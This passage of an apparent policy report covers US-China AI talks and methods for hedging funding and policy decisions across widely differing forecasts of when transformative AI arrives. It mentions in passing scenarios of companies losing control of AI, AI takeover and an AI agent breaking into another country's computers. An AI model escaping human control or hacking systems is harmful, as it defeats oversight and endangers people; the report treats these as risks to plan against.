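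After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The statements match closely, except that China's calls it an AI dialogue. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

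For an incident channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, said Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said the two would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff for the job. The channel would likely be used if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought relations might not allow much more than the summit's limited results, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

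The dialogue became somewhat more substantive in November. Before travelling to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

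The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. The agreement also didn't cover how either country trains or tests civilian AI. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

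The United States and China continued to compete over chips. Three days before their presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left those disputes unresolved.

Amodei has meanwhile turned to domestic law and to his own company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for American legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about 6% of two years, the upper end of his September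 proposal.

The dialogue could still lead to something larger. The superpowers set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban in August, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. Nothing Bessent has described would limit what the United States or China builds. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

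## How to hedge when forecasters differ by fifteen years or more

A government that works out inspection methods before anyone is ready to sign a treaty is hedging, because it spends a little money now on something it may need in 2029, in 2041 or never. Funders and officials can plan the rest of their work the same way, without deciding whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right about AI timelines.

### Averaging the forecasts instead of the medians

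Suppose one forecaster's median is 2030 and another's is 2045. The average of the two medians falls in 2037, though neither forecaster necessarily thinks that year is especially likely. A planner who gets everything ready for 2037 will be seven years late if AI arrives in 2030. If it arrives in 2045, her plans will be eight years old, and she will have passed up slower projects that could have done more good.

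Averaging the probabilities takes both dangers into account. Both forecasters in the table are invented, but A thinks somewhat like Kokotajlo, and B's numbers are close to Erdil's from April 2025.

| Forecaster | Early arrival (by about 2030) | Middle arrival (2030s) | Late arrival (2040s, later or never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Average | 35% | 25% | 40% |

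Someone who prepared only for the 2030s would ignore 75% of the combined probability. The combined forecast's median, around 2036, is no better as a summary. Another way to combine the forecasts is to multiply A's and B's probabilities for each period, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. That gives 30%, 31% and 39%. This method moves some probability into the 2030s, where A and B agree, so the simple average is the more cautious choice for anyone worried about the extremes.

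Medians also leave out how unsure each forecaster is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Medians of 2030 and 2045 have a standard deviation of 7.5 years. If each forecaster's own uncertainty also has a standard deviation of 7.5 years, the standard deviation of the combined forecast is 7.5 × √2, or 10.6 years.

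Before averaging forecasts, a planner has to make sure that they are about the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a panel median of 2050 for the year when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. To count, the AI must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human workers it matches. The median expert gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, or 20% after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The panel therefore leans even further towards late arrival than B does. But a planner worried about AI takeover should move the panel's dates earlier, because AI could be dangerous while it still costs ten times as much as a person and before most experts agree that AGI has arrived.

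Small differences in wording can matter as much as definitions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median answer was about 1 in 15 million. That is 750,000 times smaller, so an average of the two answers would be meaningless.

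### How much weight a good track record deserves

A simple average treats A and B as equally reliable, but people who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* surveyed experts at the end of 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

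Other results support this. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts from 2022 and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd found that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

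This evidence is weaker than it looks. A reader of the institute's survey report pointed out that the programming test had only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven percentage points. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which none of those models had solved.

Forecasters have also proved their skill mainly over short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, but 2045 is about 7,000 days away. Erdil could be wrong about programming tests and still be right that experiments, data and chips will hold AI back later. He has already moved his own median earlier, so a planner who uses his new date and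 also gives his forecasts less weight because of the old one may be correcting the same mistake twice.

A planner can still put a number on the adjustment. If *w* is the weight on A, and *L* is the probability each forecaster gave to what then happened, the new weight is:

**w′ = w × L_A / (w × L_A + (1 − w) × L_B)**

If A had assigned recent progress twice the probability that B did, A's weight would rise from one half to two thirds, and the combined forecast would become 43% early, 25% middle and 32% late. On the present evidence, a planner could defend any weight on A between about one half and two thirds.

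### Expected value and regret give different answers

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects: an emergency plan in case a company loses control of its AI; an institution that is slow to build, such as an international inspectorate; or a general-purpose capacity, such as a team of government experts who can test models and investigate accidents of any kind.

| Project | Good done, early arrival | Good done, middle arrival | Good done, late arrival | Expected value, A | Expected value, B | Expected value, average | Largest regret |
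|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 4.65 | 9 |
| Slow institution | 0 | 6 | 10 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 10 |
| General-purpose capacity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Under the average forecast, the emergency plan is worth 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.40 × 1, or 4.65. The slow institution comes first with 5.5, but the emergency plan overtakes it if A gets more than about 59% of the weight. Starting from equal weights, A would reach that share if A had given recent progress only about 1.4 times the probability B did. General-purpose capacity is both forecasters' second choice, but no weighting puts it first.

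General-purpose capacity comes first for a funder who wants to minimise her largest regret, where regret is the gap between what a project achieves and what the best project would have achieved for the same AI arrival date. The emergency plan's largest regret is 9 units, because the plan does 1 unit of good if AI arrives late, when the institution would have done 10. The institution's largest regret is 10 units, because the institution does nothing if AI arrives early, when the plan would have done 10. General-purpose capacity never falls more than 5 units short of the best project.

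In his July interview, Ord said that choosing a plan to minimise regret is a common mistake people make about timelines. People can feel foolish afterwards about a decision that was right when they made it. In the example, minimising regret reduces the expected good by half a unit. The rule also doesn't depend on how likely each date is, so the funder would choose general-purpose capacity even if early arrival had only a 1% chance.

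It can also give the odd result that a project the funder turns down changes which of the other three she should pick. Suppose somebody offers her a fourth project that does 15 units of good if AI arrives early and none otherwise. It is worth 5.25 under the average forecast, less than the institution, and its largest regret is 10, so neither rule selects it. But its high payoff in the early case raises the largest regret of general-purpose capacity from 5 to 10, which leaves the emergency plan with the smallest, at 9.

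Using regret is more defensible when nobody trusts the probabilities, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's position, or when A and B jointly control the money and neither will give way. In other cases, regret works better as a warning than as a rule. The funder can see from a regret of 10 which date would leave her with nothing, and then look for a cheap way to fix that.

### Why most funders should split the budget

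A funder rarely has to choose only one project, and the first million dollars usually does more good than the tenth. Suppose each project's benefit grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so a quarter of the money buys half the benefit. If *v* is a project's expected value with full funding, the best share for project *i* is:

**xᵢ = vᵢ² / Σv²**

| Weight on A | Emergency plan | Slow institution | General-purpose capacity |
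|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| One half | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| Two thirds | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| All | 58% | 11% | 31% |

If the funder could pay for only one project, moving from one half to two thirds would have switched her whole budget from the institution to the emergency plan. When she can split the budget, the same change moves about ten percentage points of it. General-purpose capacity gets between a quarter and a third of the money whichever forecaster is right.

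With equal weights, the split does about 8.2 units of good if AI arrives early or in the 2030s and 9.7 if it arrives late. The funder gets this protection at every date just by maximising expected value, so she doesn't need a separate rule about regret.

The square-root assumption suits grants to separate researchers better than it suits an inspectorate, which may achieve nothing until it has a headquarters and trained staff. If the inspectorate needed at least half the budget to function, giving it half would reduce the total expected value by less than 1%. A small funder who couldn't afford that could specialise in one of the other projects and leave the inspectorate to a richer funder.

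### Robust decision making

All these calculations start with probabilities, whereas robust decision making starts with a plan. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the method for problems on which experts disagree deeply. Planners test the plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan to remove that weakness and test it again. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to prepare for droughts of unknown severity.

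Suppose the funder in the example wants at least 4 units of expected good and keeps the chance of middle arrival at 25%. The emergency plan meets this target if the chance of early arrival is at least 28%, and the slow institution meets it if that chance is at most 50%. If her estimate is between those figures, she doesn't need to settle on an exact number, because both projects meet her target.

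The next step is to change the institution so that it also helps if AI arrives early. Suppose it spends part of its budget on a small team that can respond to accidents from the first year, which raises its early payoff from 0 to 3 and lowers its late payoff from 10 to 9. Its expected value rises to 6.15, higher than that of any original project, and it meets the target as long as the chance of early arrival is no more than 71%. Britain's AI Security Institute already combines the two kinds of work by testing current models and funding long-term alignment research.

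The method still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the target and the futures to test. If nobody thinks to include a war over Taiwan, a plan that depends on Taiwanese chips will look robust.

### Agreeing now on what to do later

Some decisions can wait for evidence if people agree in advance on what evidence would settle them. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky proposed "if-then commitments" for AI companies. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to delay it until ordinary users couldn't easily get that help.

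Funders and governments could use the same kind of conditional commitment for timelines. A and B don't have to agree on the date to sign one. Suppose an emergency response would cost 10 units, and A puts the chance of seeing the sign that triggers it at 60%, while B puts it at 10%. B then expects to pay only 1 unit for a promise that A values highly. In return, A can promise to move money into slow institutions if the sign hasn't appeared by 2031.

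Bargains like this look more promising than trying to persuade the other side. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either specialists or superforecasters, even though they were rewarded for sharing their best arguments. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds about AI. The worried participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

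A useful sign must be something A expects and B doesn't. Much of what AI will do in 2027 won't qualify. Erdil, whose median is 2040, told Patel he expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both happen, that will be no reason to abandon his forecast. The thresholds in the next table are proposals, and a real commitment would need exact definitions.

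| Date it points to | Proposed sign | Response to agree on now |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Outside evaluators find that AI has made a leading company's progress at least four times as fast as its historical rate, without many more chips | Start the emergency plan, release reserve funds, and put evaluators inside the other leading companies |
| Middle | By 2030 AI writes nearly all code, but evaluators find that people still choose the research questions, and AI revenue is still growing by more than 50% a year | Favour projects that finish by about 2035, and put safeguards into new chips |
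| Late | At the end of 2030 AI still fails more than a fifth of eight-hour software tasks, or AI revenue has grown by less than 20% a year for two years | Move reserve funds into doctorates, foundational research and permanent institutions |

The first threshold is higher than the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, about twice as fast as before, so one company's existing acceleration wouldn't trigger it. The eight-hour test comes from the panel's spring survey, in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of passing it by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. It would be a real surprise if AI hadn't passed by then, but a pass would prove little. Revenue is worth watching because Erdil's argument implies that its growth will slow. In August, Lifland and colleagues added revenue and how much AI speeds up coding to a model that had previously relied on the length of the tasks AI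 can do.

### Signs that come late or that people dispute

A warning sign is useless if the response takes longer than the warning allows. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, as in one of Lifland's scenarios, and an emergency plan takes nine months to carry out. If evaluators need three months to confirm the sign and the company disputes it for another three, only six months remain to carry out the nine-month plan.

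Planners can choose an earlier sign, but it will also appear more often when AI isn't about to arrive. The table starts from the average forecast's 35% chance of early arrival.

| Type of sign | How often it appears if AI arrives early | How often it appears otherwise | Chance of early arrival if it appears | Chance of early arrival if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but late | 80% | 20% | 68% | 12% |
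| Early but unreliable | 95% | 50% | 51% | 5% |

The early sign is a false alarm about half the time. It would still justify calling in evaluators, drafting legislation or holding back a grant for a few months, but it would be a poor reason to halt a company's training. A commitment can therefore tie small, reversible steps to the early sign and more disruptive ones to the clear sign.

People may also disagree about what the same sign means. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from various hypothetical results on AI's ability to do AI research. Some people think such an ability would transform the economy, while others doubt it. The personal blog The Random Archivist reported in *2027* that OpenAI had rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for self-improvement in November, and that Google co-founder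 Sergey Brin had said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". People would already disagree about whether a vague commitment to act "when AI begins improving itself" applied.

It would help to name the judge, the measurement and the deadline in advance, and to make action the default unless the judge finds that the sign hasn't appeared. The judge shouldn't be the company that would have to stop. Somebody also has to be able to enforce the commitment, or it may be dropped, as Anthropic's promise to pause was.

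AI forecasters may eventually make it easier to choose which signs to watch. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions and cost far less than a team of superforecasters. But planners need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely AI is to arrive within two years if coding speeds up fourfold. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago.

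### If 2027 or 2030 passes quietly

Officials who act on a warning will want to know what went wrong if nothing happens, and they have already heard several bad predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 of the loudest public forecasts about AI. By September it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The failures include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions aren't a fair sample of all forecasts, but they are the ones officials remember, so many officials may recall false alarms from a period when, as Todd found, most forecasters were too cautious.

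If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, A's forecasts should get less weight, but still some. A gave this outcome a 40% chance, and B gave it 90%. Someone who had trusted them equally should reduce A's share of the weight from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. If A had claimed to be 95% sure of early arrival, A's share would fall to 5%, because the same outcome counts more against a more confident forecast.

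Once early arrival is ruled out, the combined chance of arrival in the 2030s rises from 25% to 25 / 65, or 38%. An official who closed the emergency team because nothing had happened by 2030 would be doing so just as the risk for the next ten years had risen.

Some forecasts also depend on conditions that listeners forget. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was only slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that it might come in 2028 or 2029. He also expects people to lose control of AI only if nobody substantially slows the companies down. If governments do slow them and nothing terrible happens, his critics may say his prediction failed, so he should repeat the condition whenever he gives the date.

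### Giving officials a wide forecast

In Forethought's newsletter, Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution from before the November revision to an intelligent policymaker, who replies that the forecaster apparently has no idea when AI will come and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, though it omits some of what the forecaster knows. It is certainly better than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five years.

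But an official can misuse that answer by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, or by waiting for the experts to agree. Ord thinks they probably won't agree until AI is nearly here, when only the bluntest measures will still be possible.

Probabilities for a few periods are harder to misuse than a single year or "nobody knows". Using the average forecast, an adviser could tell a minister that transformative AI has about a one in three chance of arriving by 2030, a one in four chance in the 2030s, and a two in five chance of coming later or never. The adviser should also say what "transformative" means, and whether the prediction is about when AI will be able to do the work or when employers will use it.

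She should add, before the minister asks, that if nothing has happened by 2030, the chance for the following decade will be nearly two in five. A minister who hears this in 2026 will find it harder to treat an uneventful few years as proof that the warnings were wrong. Finally, she should attach a decision to each period, such as an emergency plan for the first and a training budget for the last, so that the minister knows what to approve.

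### Which interventions hold up across all dates

A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a table that roughly rates each intervention at each possible arrival date, so that planners could find the work that is useful at every date. The table below does this. Its ratings are this report's synthesis of the evidence on each intervention, not measurements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move many of them by one step. They show leverage at each date, not how likely the date is.

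Almost any budget should include interventions that would be useful whenever AI arrives, but they shouldn't take up all of it. For example, foundational research and building a safety community in China would do little by 2030, but could be among the most valuable projects if AI arrives in the 2040s. Work that could do harm if AI arrives at a particular time, such as confidently predicting a single year in public, needs a much stronger justification than work that would merely be useless.

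| Intervention | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival | Does it hold up across all dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights and company computers | High | High | Medium | Yes, because later companies will also have models to protect |
| Technical experts, inspection powers and incident reporting in government | Medium | High | High | Yes, if governments keep paying for the staff |
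| DNA screening and other defences against misuse | Medium | High | High | Yes, because AI can help criminals long before full automation |
| Public warnings that give a range of dates | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| One-year research fellowships | Medium | High | Medium | Mostly, while the field has enough supervisors |
| Rules for companies that spend above a set amount on AI | Medium | High | Medium | Mostly, but they miss cheap models |
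| Draft treaties and inspection methods | Low | High | High | Partly, since early use would probably need a crisis |
| Testing and monitoring today's models | High | Medium | Low | No, though the testers' experience lasts longer than the tests |
| Emergency plans for losing control of AI | High | Medium | Low | Only if somebody keeps updating them |
| Safeguards built into chips | Low | Medium | High | No, because old chips take years to replace |
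| Doctorates and new research fields | Low | Medium | High | No |
| Foundational alignment research | Low | Medium | High | No, and it may fail at any date |
| A safety community in China | Low | Medium | High | No |
| Fixed training-compute thresholds | Medium | Low | Low | No, unless officials keep revising them |
| Export controls on AI chips | Medium | Low, possibly harmful | Low, possibly harmful | No |
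| Confident public predictions of a single year | Medium | Harmful | Harmful | No |
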